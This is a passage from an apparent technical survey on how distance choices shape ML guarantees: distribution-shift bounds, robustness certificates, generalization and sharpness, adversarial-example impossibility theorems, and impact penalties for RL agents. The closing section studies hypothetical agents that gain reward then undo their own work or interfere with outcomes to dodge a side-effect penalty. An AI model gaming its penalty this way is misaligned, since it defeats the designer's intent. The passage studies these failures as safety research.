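The second row is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. It has no reverse because moving a thousandth of the probability to a case that P never produces makes KL infinite, while total variation is only 0.001. Similarly, if P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean and Q has twice the variance, chi-squared is infinite but KL is only 0.15.

The third row follows from the two ground costs. If a fraction TV of the probability moves a distance of at most D, the average distance moved, W₁, is at most D · TV. If D is infinite, total variation gives no bound on W₁, because the 5% in the second shift could move any distance. Conversely, moving every point by a tiny amount can raise total variation to 1 while W₁ stays close to zero.

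Text is an exception because two different texts are at least one edit apart. With edit distance as the ground metric, s = 1, so total variation can't exceed W₁. If the optimal transport plan makes an average of 0.05 edits per text, it changes at most 5% of the texts.

Even where one distance metric can be converted to another, each step loses some precision. For the driving data, the chi-squared divergence is 0.111, which gives a KL divergence of at most 0.105 and so a total variation distance of at most 0.23, while the actual total variation distance is 0.1.

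### Certificates for shifted images

Robustness certificates for single images already cover one kind of distribution shift. If every image moves by at most ε and keeps its label, accuracy can't fall below the certified accuracy at radius ε, so the certificates give a guarantee over a W∞ ball of radius ε.

Certified accuracy also gives a bound for shifts measured in W₁. If a shift moves images by an average distance of w, at most w/ε of them can move further than ε, so accuracy after the shift is at least the certified accuracy at radius ε minus w/ε. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. For a shift with w = 0.01, its accuracy is guaranteed to be at least about 74.6%, ignoring the sampling error in the 81.7%.

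Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) also built guarantees for shifts directly, by training neural networks to be robust over a Wasserstein ball. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the method fixes a large penalty λ in the dual formula instead of enforcing a chosen radius. With squared ℓ2 distance as the ground cost, subtracting λ · ‖z′ − z‖₂² then outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the inner maximization problem has a single peak that simple methods can find. A large λ corresponds to a small ball, so this works only when the required robustness is small. The choice of ground cost and ball size therefore depends partly on what makes the inner problem easy to solve.

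*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) adapts randomized smoothing, which averages a model's accuracy over noisy copies of each image. For any two images, these averages differ by at most the total variation between the distributions of their noisy copies. If the images are a distance t apart in ℓ2 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this total variation is 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This function of t is concave, so its average over all the moves in a transport plan is at most its value at the average move. The smoothed model's accuracy therefore falls by at most 2Φ(W₁/2σ) − 1, where the Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average move of any plan that transports the original distribution to the shifted one.

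With σ = 0.25 and W₁ = 0.1, the formula allows smoothed accuracy to fall by at most 16 percentage points, so an accuracy of 80% stays above 64%. For the earlier shift, which moves 5% of the probability a distance of 10, the formula allows a fall of 68 percentage points, although the true fall can't exceed 5.

They also certified performance under changes in colour, brightness and saturation by randomizing those properties instead of the pixels. The ground cost is then the size of the adjustment, so recolouring a whole photograph counts as a small move. Two images are infinitely far apart if no such adjustment turns one into the other. In all these certificates, an example keeps its label when its input changes.

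### Using two distances at once

Applying the two basic bounds one after the other handles a shift in which every input moves by 0.1 and then 5% of them move anywhere. Neither bound is enough alone. The small moves change the expected loss by at most 2 × 0.1 and the large ones by at most 0.05, so the total change is at most 0.25.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an ambiguity set of this kind. In a Lévy–Prokhorov set, every point may first move by up to ε, and then a fraction ρ of the probability may move anywhere. The set is a total variation ball when ε = 0 and a W∞ ball when ρ = 0.

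They apply it to conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The standard method has three steps:

1. Take labelled examples that the model didn't train on, and give each a score for how badly its true label fits the model's prediction.
2. Find a threshold that, say, 90% of these scores don't exceed.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

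If new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, the prediction set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, after a small correction for sample size. Aolaritei and colleagues show that if a shift can change a fraction ρ of the scores arbitrarily and the rest by at most ε, the worst-case threshold is exactly the (90% + ρ) quantile of the original scores plus ε. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a user would take the 95th percentile and add 0.1. If ρ is 10% or more, no finite threshold is enough, because an adversary can give a tenth of the cases arbitrarily high scores.

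In this formula, ε measures movement in the scores. If inputs and labels move by up to ε and the score has Lipschitz constant k, the scores move by up to kε, so the bound still depends on the ground norm through k. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same sets for safe planning.

A Lévy–Prokhorov set is larger than either of the balls it combines. When there are several sources of data, balls can also be combined by intersecting them, which makes the set smaller. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small hospital that has few records of its own but can use data from a large medical centre with different patients. Each source gets its own ball, and the ambiguity set contains only the distributions that lie in every ball.

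They match each distance to a fault in the data:

| Fault in the data | Distance | Meaning of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise with a known limit | W∞ | the limit on the noise |
| Outliers | total variation | the fraction of outliers |
| Samples from a different population | W₂ | the size of the shift |

This is a better reason for choosing a distance than convention, because each radius corresponds to something an engineer might be able to check. But the intersection is harder to compute with. For W₂ balls, even deciding whether any distribution lies in all of them is NP-hard, and known exact methods consider every combination of one data point per source, which is a billion combinations for three sources of 1,000 points each.

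Şen and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the worst loss, which keeps the guarantee valid but may make it weaker than necessary. In one experiment, they trained a classifier from noisy summary statistics. Compared with training on a single ambiguity set, their method roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance.

An intersection also relies on more assumptions. If one radius is too small for its ball to contain the true distribution, the intersection excludes that distribution too, regardless of the other sources. If each ball has up to a 5% chance of excluding the true distribution, an intersection of four may have up to a 20% chance.

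### Distributions on different spaces

All the distances so far require P and Q to describe the same kind of object. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) considers a policymaker who needs to know how a disease spreads from person to person but only has data from a social network. No ground cost measures the distance between a user account and a physical contact.

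The Gromov–Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by comparing distances within each space. Computing it involves searching for a matching that sends pairs of nearby points in one space to pairs of nearby points in the other.

A distribution on a curve illustrates the difference between Wasserstein and Gromov–Wasserstein balls. A decision-maker sees 40 samples from the curve and wants to know the probabilities on a bent copy of it in three dimensions. One approach is to estimate those probabilities and draw a Wasserstein ball around the estimate. The true distribution is at a squared distance of 0.0340 from the estimate, but a misleading distribution that leaves out almost a third of the curve is slightly closer, at 0.0333. Every Wasserstein ball around the estimate that contains the true distribution therefore contains the misleading one too. The squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance from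 the original samples is at most 0.024 for the true distribution and at least 0.035 for the misleading one, so a Gromov–Wasserstein ball around the samples can include the first and exclude the second.

This example was built to make the point, and the opposite can also happen. Moving every input by the same amount in the same direction leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is zero however far the inputs move. A ball of any radius around P therefore contains every translated copy of P, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them.

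### Shifts in real data

Most of these guarantees are easiest to interpret when the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In real shifts, the correct answers often change. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using more than 86,000 model configurations, and found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common kind. For example, people with the same job, age and education may have different incomes in two regions, so a model that predicts income well in one region can fail in the other even if the inputs are distributed similarly in both.

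Whether a ball contains such a shift depends on easily overlooked details. Suppose that 10% of cases keep their inputs but change their labels. Total variation over inputs and labels together is at most 0.1, so that bound still applies. A Wasserstein ball requires a choice of distance for a label change. Kumar and colleagues make it infinite, which excludes the shift at any radius. If this distance is 1, the Wasserstein distance for the whole shift is 0.1, and if it is 10, the total is 1. The geometry of the inputs does not determine which value is right. A KL ball can contain the shift only if P already includes each affected input with its new label.

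If the incomes change but the population doesn't, every distance computed from the inputs alone is zero and misses the shift.

A later version of the study by Liu and colleagues found that distributionally robust training did no better than ordinary training on these shifts. The type of model and its tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. This is evidence that the usual balls are poor models of shifts in tabular data. It is consistent with the theorems, which cover only distributions inside the ball. It is also weak evidence about images, where a new camera may change the inputs without changing the labels.

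### Estimating the radius

In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) design controllers that keep a system, such as a robot, inside a safe region with at least a required probability. At every step, an adversary may choose any distribution of disturbances within a Wasserstein ball. If there is a real adversary, the ball's radius represents how far the adversary can shift the distribution. If the disturbances instead follow one fixed but unknown distribution, the radius allows for the error in estimating it from past data. The guarantee is then more cautious than necessary, because it also covers distributions that change from step to step.

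Statistical theory gives good guidance on the second kind of radius. In the chi-squared formula, for example, setting r = 2.7/N for N samples makes the worst-case loss equal to the average loss plus about 1.64 standard errors, which is the usual 95% upper confidence limit. Kuhn and colleagues report similar results for several f-divergences, with a radius that shrinks as 1/N.

A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution generally has a radius that shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d > 2 is the dimension of the data. With ten-dimensional data, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as many samples. A smaller radius can still give a good estimate of the loss, since a useful bound doesn't require the ball to contain the true distribution. In work that Kuhn and colleagues review, the critical rate for shrinking the radius is N^(−1/2). If the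 radius shrinks faster than that, the robustness has a negligible effect compared with ordinary sampling error.

A radius chosen for sampling error is usually much too small to cover a shift. With 1,000 samples, the chi-squared radius above is 0.0027. The day-and-night shift has a chi-squared divergence of 0.111, about 41 times that radius. Collecting more data from P shrinks the ball, so the shifted distribution stays outside it.

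Estimating the size of a shift requires data from the new distribution, or from similar shifts in the past. Total variation is difficult to estimate directly, because two samples of photographs have no images in common, so the total variation between the samples is 1 even if both come from the same distribution. One alternative is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If its accuracy is a on equal numbers of each, total variation is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 70% means at least 0.4. But a guarantee requires an upper bound, and this is only a lower bound, since a better classifier might give a higher value.

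Engineers can compute the Wasserstein distance between the two samples exactly, though in high dimensions much of the result may be sampling error. To detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels, they need labels for the new cases. With enough labelled cases from Q, they could measure the model's loss on Q directly and wouldn't need a bound for that distribution. A radius is most useful for future shifts, and past shifts can only suggest how large those will be.

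## Generalization bounds and impossibility theorems that assume a geometry

Even when the distribution doesn't shift, a model usually makes more errors on new cases than on its training examples. A generalization bound is an upper limit on that gap. One family of these bounds assumes that a model with a low loss on a training example will have a similar loss on nearby cases, so it requires a distance to define "nearby". Several well-known impossibility theorems, which rule out robustness for any classifier or for any small network, also require a distance.

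### Covering the input space

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm robust if its models do about as well on a new case as on a training example close to it. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that, for each label, it has Lipschitz constant L under a metric d. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Divide the space of labelled inputs into K cells, so that all the cases in a cell have the same label and no two are more than w apart.
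2. If a new case falls in the same cell as a training example, their losses differ by at most Lw.
3. The share of new cases in each cell differs a little from the share of the n training examples there. Added up over all the cells, these differences are of order √(K/n).

The gap is therefore at most Lw plus a term proportional to √(K/n). Smaller cells reduce Lw but increase K.

K grows very quickly with dimension. If every input value lies between 0 and 1 and d is ℓ∞ distance, cells of width 0.2 are small cubes, five along each side. It takes 25 cells to fill a square, about 10 million to fill a ten-dimensional cube, and about 10²¹⁴⁷ to fill the space of 32×32 colour images. The bound is almost uninformative until there are more training examples than cells. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) calls this dependence on K problematic and looks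 for bounds that depend on the data instead. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes bounds of this kind as generally not tight. In their favour, it also reports that a weak form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for an algorithm to generalize as the training set grows, though this result doesn't determine which metric to use.

The metric affects both L and K. For example, a linear function f with 100 weights of 0.1 and inputs between 0 and 1 has an output between 0 and 10. The table shows how many cells it takes to keep f from varying by more than 1 within any cell.

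| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of f | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Largest distance between two inputs | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Permitted cell width | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cells needed | over 10⁵⁷ | over 10⁶⁹ | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The constant alone makes f look 100 times smoother under ℓ1 than under ℓ∞, but distances under ℓ1 are up to 100 times larger, and the product of the first two rows is always 10. The cell counts do differ, because the volume of a cell of a given width depends on the norm. (A cell of width w can't have more volume than a ball of radius w/2, which gives the lower limits for ℓ1 and ℓ2.)

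ℓ1 needs the fewest cells for f, but not for every function. If a function simply returns its first input, its Lipschitz constant is 1 under all three norms. Keeping its variation within a cell to a tenth of its range takes 10¹⁰⁰ cells under ℓ∞, over 10¹⁶⁹ under ℓ2 and over 10²⁵⁷ under ℓ1.

A distance defined using f would do far better than any of these. If the distance between x and x′ is |f(x) − f(x′)|, ten cells are enough. But *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that the partition must be fixed in advance, so nobody may train a model first and then choose cells to suit it. Someone who already knew which combination of inputs mattered could legitimately choose this distance, and the bound would then be small because of that person's knowledge of the task.

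Errors in L also affect the bound. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid and softmax functions have ℓ2 Lipschitz constants of 1/4 and 1/2. Earlier papers gave 1 for both, an overestimate that leaves a bound valid but makes it looser.

### Margins and changes of units

A classifier with a large margin can use larger cells. As in the margin certificates, if the lead at a training example is m, the prediction stays the same within a distance of m/L, where L is the lead's Lipschitz constant. Von Luxburg and Bousquet had already studied Lipschitz classifiers on general metric spaces in 2004, treating the inverse of the Lipschitz constant as the margin.

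The ratio m/L doesn't depend on the units of the output, because multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10. But m/L does change with the units of the input. Recording pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides L by 255 and leaves m unchanged, so m/L becomes 255 times as large. Dividing m/L by D, the largest distance between two inputs, gives m/(LD), which stays the same under both changes.

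Such ratios still change if only some of the inputs change units. Suppose a score is 10 times a person's height in metres plus 0.1 times their weight in kilograms, with heights spanning 1 metre and weights spanning 100 kilograms. Under ℓ2, L is about 10 and D is about 100, so LD is about 1,000. If heights are in centimetres and the formula is adjusted so that each person's score stays the same, L is about 0.14 and D is about 141, so LD is 20. For a margin m of 2, m/(LD) rises from 0.002 to 0.1, and the number of balls of radius m/L needed to cover the inputs falls from about a thousand to a few dozen.

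In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) make the same objection to judging a model by its gradients. Routine preprocessing, such as rescaling each feature to the same spread, can greatly change the relative size of the gradient at different inputs.

### Rescaling the layers of a network

Dinh and colleagues mainly target a distance between settings of a network's weights. A long-standing idea is that a network generalizes well if its weights lie at a flat minimum, where the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum, the loss rises quickly. Measuring how much the weights change requires a distance, which has usually been ℓ2.

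Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two successive layers, then

loss(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = loss(θ₁, θ₂) for every α > 0,

because the two settings compute exactly the same function. Differentiating this twice shows what happens to the curvature of the loss. Moving from (θ₁, θ₂) to (αθ₁, θ₂/α) divides the second derivatives for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the second layer by α². Any minimum with some curvature therefore has an equivalent that is as sharp as anyone likes.

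The smallest case has two weights, u and v, and one training example with input 1 and correct output 1. The squared loss is (uv − 1)², which is zero whenever uv = 1. The table gives three measures of sharpness for three settings of the same network.

| u | v | Largest curvature | Worst loss within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 | Worst loss if each weight changes by up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
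| 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.04 |

The first and last settings are 99 apart in ℓ2, although they make the same prediction for every positive or negative input.

Dinh and colleagues prove that the connected region of low loss around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume, so all minima are equally flat when flatness is measured by volume. If engineers may also rewrite the weights in another form, such as a length and a direction, they can make a minimum look arbitrarily flat or sharp.

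The last column of the table shows a form of adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021. It measures each change relative to the size of the weight. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) prove that rescaling can't affect this form of adaptive sharpness. If c lists the factors that rescale the weights, every allowed change δ to the old weights corresponds to an allowed change c·δ to the new ones, and the two altered networks compute the same function.

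Other measures aim for the same invariance. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two of them, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix to measure a change in the weights by how much it alters the network's predictions. In theory, no smooth rewriting of the weights affects this measure, but the paper has to estimate the matrix from data, and the estimate is only roughly invariant. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that is invariant to rescaling but not to non-linear rewriting, and warns that invariance is necessary but not sufficient for predicting generalization.

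### How well sharpness predicts generalization

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on trained models and found little sign that flatter ones do better. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation was never above 0.04, even on a test where the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Among versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did consistently worse on images from shifted distributions. Sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or harm generalization.

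A simple model illustrates why no single measure works everywhere. The model is linear in its inputs, with coefficients β, but stores each coefficient as a product of two weights. With a suitable rescaling, the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights measures ‖β‖1, and the worst rise measures ‖β‖∞. A small ‖β‖1 is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, while ‖β‖∞ suits tasks where many inputs matter about equally. Both measures are invariant to rescaling, but the choice between them depends on the data.

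Results are better when sharpness is combined with a measure of the network's size. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take pairs of models in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that model still has the larger gap between test and training loss. Guessing would give 50%. They measure sharpness using either infinitesimal changes to the weights or large random ones, typically half the size of each weight. They measure complexity by either the ℓ2 norm of the weights or a "function norm", which is the ℓ2 size of the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs after centring.

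| Models | Small changes, weight norm | Large changes, weight norm | Large changes, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 without normalization | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without normalization | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Four architectures together | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without normalization | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

The radius matters a great deal. All three columns use changes relative to each weight's size, so invariance to rescaling doesn't explain the difference between the first and second. The function norm depends only on what the network computes, which probably explains why it still works when the models have different architectures. The function norm fails for one kind of network, and Cheng and colleagues don't know whether better measures would fix this.

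These findings conflict less with those of Andriushchenko and colleagues than they seem to. Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly studied test error, which can be high even when the generalization gap is small if the model also does badly on its training data. The percentages also leave out every pair in which one model is flatter and the other is less complex. Both studies rely on correlations among trained models, which do not bound the error of any particular model.

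### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that takes up a sizable fraction of the space lies close to almost every point outside it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Several papers use it to argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable.

Consider a classifier that gives one label to half of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and another label to the rest. If it divides the sphere at the equator, about 99.4% of points are within 0.05 of the other label, because a random point's height above or below the equator is typically only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Two random points, by comparison, are about 1.4 apart. By the isoperimetric inequality, any other way of dividing the sphere in half leaves at least as many points within 0.05 of the other label.

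*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) proves an impossibility theorem for data on a sphere, using geodesic distance, the shortest path along the surface. The theorem allows any data distribution in which no region is too much denser than it would be under a uniform distribution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes this line of argument as showing that, if the maximum density stays bounded, the probability that an input is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

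The density condition is very demanding. In the example, the points of one hemisphere that are more than 0.05 from the other make up 0.28% of the sphere. If a class is at most U times as dense as an even spread, at most U × 0.28% of its inputs can be that safe. This limit is 2.8% for U = 10, but it exceeds 100% for U = 1,000, so the theorem no longer rules out a robust classifier at that radius. Natural images are far denser than this. If each of a class's 3,072 pixel values merely stayed within half of the possible range, the density of the class would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, times that of an even spread.

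Images also don't lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues prove a second theorem for a cube, again for classes with bounded density. It guarantees adversarial examples that are small in ℓ2 relative to a typical image, but its guarantee for ℓ∞ is much weaker. A simple classifier shows why the ℓ∞ guarantee has to be weaker. Suppose images are spread evenly over the cube and the classifier checks only whether the first pixel value is above 0.5. On about 94% of images, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can't alter its answer, whatever the number of dimensions. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 can always reverse the answer, and 0.5 is small compared with the typical ℓ2 length of such an image, about 32. In ℓ∞, however, a change of 0.5 is large enough to turn any image entirely grey.

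These theorems count any change of prediction as a failure. If the true label changes at the equator, the hemisphere classifier labels every point on the sphere correctly, including the "adversarial examples" that 99.4% of its inputs still have within a distance of 0.05.

Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by starting from a classifier's errors. Their result holds for any metric and distribution that together show concentration of measure, provided the classifier makes at least a few errors. *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes the method, which expands the set of errors by ε in every direction. On the sphere above, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of points, at least 99% of points are within about 0.084 of an error. The argument doesn't apply to a perfect classifier because it has no errors to expand.

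Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be concentrated, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a set of very small volume. (Concentration of measure is almost the opposite, since it describes probability that no small region can hold.) They assume ℓ2 perturbations and data inside a ball of radius 1, but no particular distribution. If S is the set of a class's inputs that are safe from changes of size ε, expanding S by ε must still leave it inside the ball, so S fills at most (1 − ε)ᵈ of the ball's volume in d dimensions. For ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, that is about 10⁻¹⁴¹.

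Natural images may well be this concentrated, because almost every random setting of the pixels looks like noise. If they are, the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable for natural images. But concentration doesn't guarantee robustness, since two classes can each fill a tiny volume and still lie very close together.

The geometry can also come from the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights.

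### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) use related mathematics in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* to prove that a network needs about nd parameters to fit n training labels smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz constant, where d is the number of input dimensions. Without the smoothness requirement, roughly n parameters are enough. The result uses the ℓ2 metric and assumes that the inputs follow a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, such as a Gaussian, or a mixture of such distributions.

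The labels in the theorem are partly random, and the network fits them more closely than it could by learning only the predictable part. In outline, with inputs of length about 1:

1. Isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant. If its Lipschitz constant is L, its values typically differ from their average by only about L/√d.
2. A function chosen in advance is therefore very unlikely to match the random part of n labels. The probability is roughly exp(−nd/L²).
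3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) substantially different functions, provided that its weights aren't enormous. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

Up to constants and logarithms, L is therefore at least √(nd/p). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, an L of about 1 would require 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million, parameters. This figure is only an illustration, since neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information and images therefore probably don't satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions.

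A function's Lipschitz constant under ℓ1 can be smaller than its ℓ2 constant by a factor of up to √d. The bound therefore falls to √(n/p) under ℓ1, and a constant of 1 no longer requires extra parameters. This is mostly a change of scale, because Gaussian inputs with an ℓ2 length of about 1 have an ℓ1 length of order √d, so a constant of 1 allows much larger changes in output under ℓ1.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the condition on the distribution and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded space. Their lower bound for networks is √(n/p), without the factor of √d. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) for every function that fits the data, however many parameters it has. This bound comes from a covering argument. Among n points in a bounded space, some must be within about n^(−1/d) of each other, and if their labels differ, the function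 must be steep between them. With 50,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072, so this bound matters only for inputs with few dimensions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have recently extended the universal law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses.

The law bounds the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. A network could be steep only far from any natural input, which would not affect a robustness certificate. The law also applies only to networks that fit the random part of their labels.

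### Parameters for robust memorization

Kim and colleagues' results on robust memorization apply to balls around the training points and assume no data distribution. They define the radius as a fraction ρ of the largest possible radius in the same norm, so changing the units does not affect their bounds, but changing the norm does.

Their dataset for the lower bounds contains the origin, with one label, and the d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, with the other label. If the first layer has fewer than d units, its output is constant along at least one line through the origin, and the network gives the same output for any two inputs whose difference lies on that line. Under ℓ∞, every line through the origin passes within ½ of one of the d points, so for any ρ above ½ the layer needs all d units. Under ℓ2, a line can stay almost 1 away from all of them, so the layer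 needs only about ρ²d units.

The table gives their bounds for N > d. Fitting N points without any robustness takes about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column shows the largest ρ for which they prove that fitting the points robustly takes no more parameters than that.

| Norm | Units required in the first layer | Largest ρ shown to cost nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | no useful bound | 1/(5Nd) |
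| ℓ2 | ρ²d | 1/(5N√d) |
| ℓ∞ | d if ρ > ½, otherwise ρ²d | 1/(5Nd) |

For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, the free radius is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the maximum under ℓ2 and 1 × 10⁻⁹ under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which is smaller than any practical certificate uses.

For larger radii under ℓ2, Kim and colleagues show that about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters are enough and that some datasets need at least about ρ²d². With 50,000 points and ρ = ½, these bounds differ by a factor of about 12,500, so the number of parameters actually needed is very uncertain. The upper bounds for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are d² times higher at the same ρ, and the theorem gives no upper bound for these norms once ρ exceeds 1/√d. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ bounds come from fitting each ball inside a larger ℓ2 ball, and this conversion may account for many of the extra parameters.

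## Penalties on an agent's side effects

Designers often train agents, which are AI systems that act on the world, by reinforcement learning. The agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward usually covers the task and little else. If a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room quickly, nothing discourages it from knocking over a vase on the way. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but can't list everything else the robot might damage.

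An impact penalty replaces the list with a general measure of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure d separately, and only d is a distance.

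A penalty implies a radius without stating it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that the best behaviour under a given penalty weight β is also the best under some fixed limit on impact. The designer doesn't know this limit in advance. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) warn that someone who lowers the weight step by step, waiting for the agent to do something useful, might go straight from an agent that does nothing to a dangerous one.

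### The baseline state

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but a penalty that uses it can also count changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. Under some penalties, an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because the person eating the sushi would count as a change from the starting state.

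Another baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for keeping it intact. It can reduce the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

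*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once and has no reason to reverse it. This baseline misses delayed effects unless the designer also simulates what happens next, and even then it can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. It then gains nothing by closing the door, because its actions are now compared with leaving the door open, which would also break the vase.

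### Three deviation measures

An ℓp distance between lists of features describing the world ignores whether anyone can undo a change. Pushing a box one square to the side counts the same as pushing it one square into a corner, where it is stuck for good. The most studied measures instead depend on what the agent can still do.

Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99 and the trip takes ten steps, R is 0.90. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. The three measures are:

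- unreachability: 1 − R(s; s′)
- relative reachability: (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), where x runs over all |S| states
- attainable utility: (1/n) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|, where r runs over n auxiliary rewards

An auxiliary reward represents a goal the agent isn't pursuing, and Vᵣ(s) is the most of that reward the agent could collect starting from s. Turner and colleagues, who call their method attainable utility preservation, also divide the penalty by a scaling term.

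Unreachability hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't restore the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. If the agent's task requires an irreversible change, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, further damage adds no penalty. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, so greater damage gets a larger penalty.

The attainable utility penalty is also small for changes that the agent can quickly undo. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that if the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the value of any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97 and k = 5, this bound is 4.7, compared with a possible maximum of 33.

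Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both value-difference measures, with the general form

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here x ranges over sources of value, wₓ is the weight of each source, and f converts a difference into a penalty. In relative reachability, the sources are states, each weight is 1/|S|, and f penalizes only losses. In attainable utility, the sources are auxiliary rewards, each weight is 1/n, and f is the absolute value, so gains are penalized too.

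### Charging for gains as well as losses

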